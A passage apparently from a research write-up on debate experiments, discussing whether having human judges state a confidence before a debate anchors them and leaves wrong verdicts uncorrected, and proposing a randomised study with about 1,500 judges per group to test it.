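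Anchoring on a particular answer was probably less of a problem for Michael and colleagues. Their judges knew nothing about the stories, and in 91% of debates they gave an opening probability between 45% and 55%. Starting at 50% could still have kept later probabilities too close to the middle. That would fit the judges' underconfidence below 90% in human debates, but not their overconfidence in consultancies, where they faced the same kind of unfamiliar question.

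The closest controlled evidence comes from the visual experiments in which people's final answers improved less if they had rated their confidence after their first answer. If the same is true of debates, asking judges how confident they are before a debate would leave more of their wrong verdicts uncorrected.

Researchers could test this by randomly assigning judges to give no answer before the debate, only an answer, or an answer and a number, then asking everyone the same questions afterwards. Comparing the first two groups would show the effect of committing to a side, and comparing the last two would show the effect of adding a number. Each group would need about 1,500 judges to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference at around 60% accuracy. That is roughly three times as many people as Carro and colleagues had across all their conditions.
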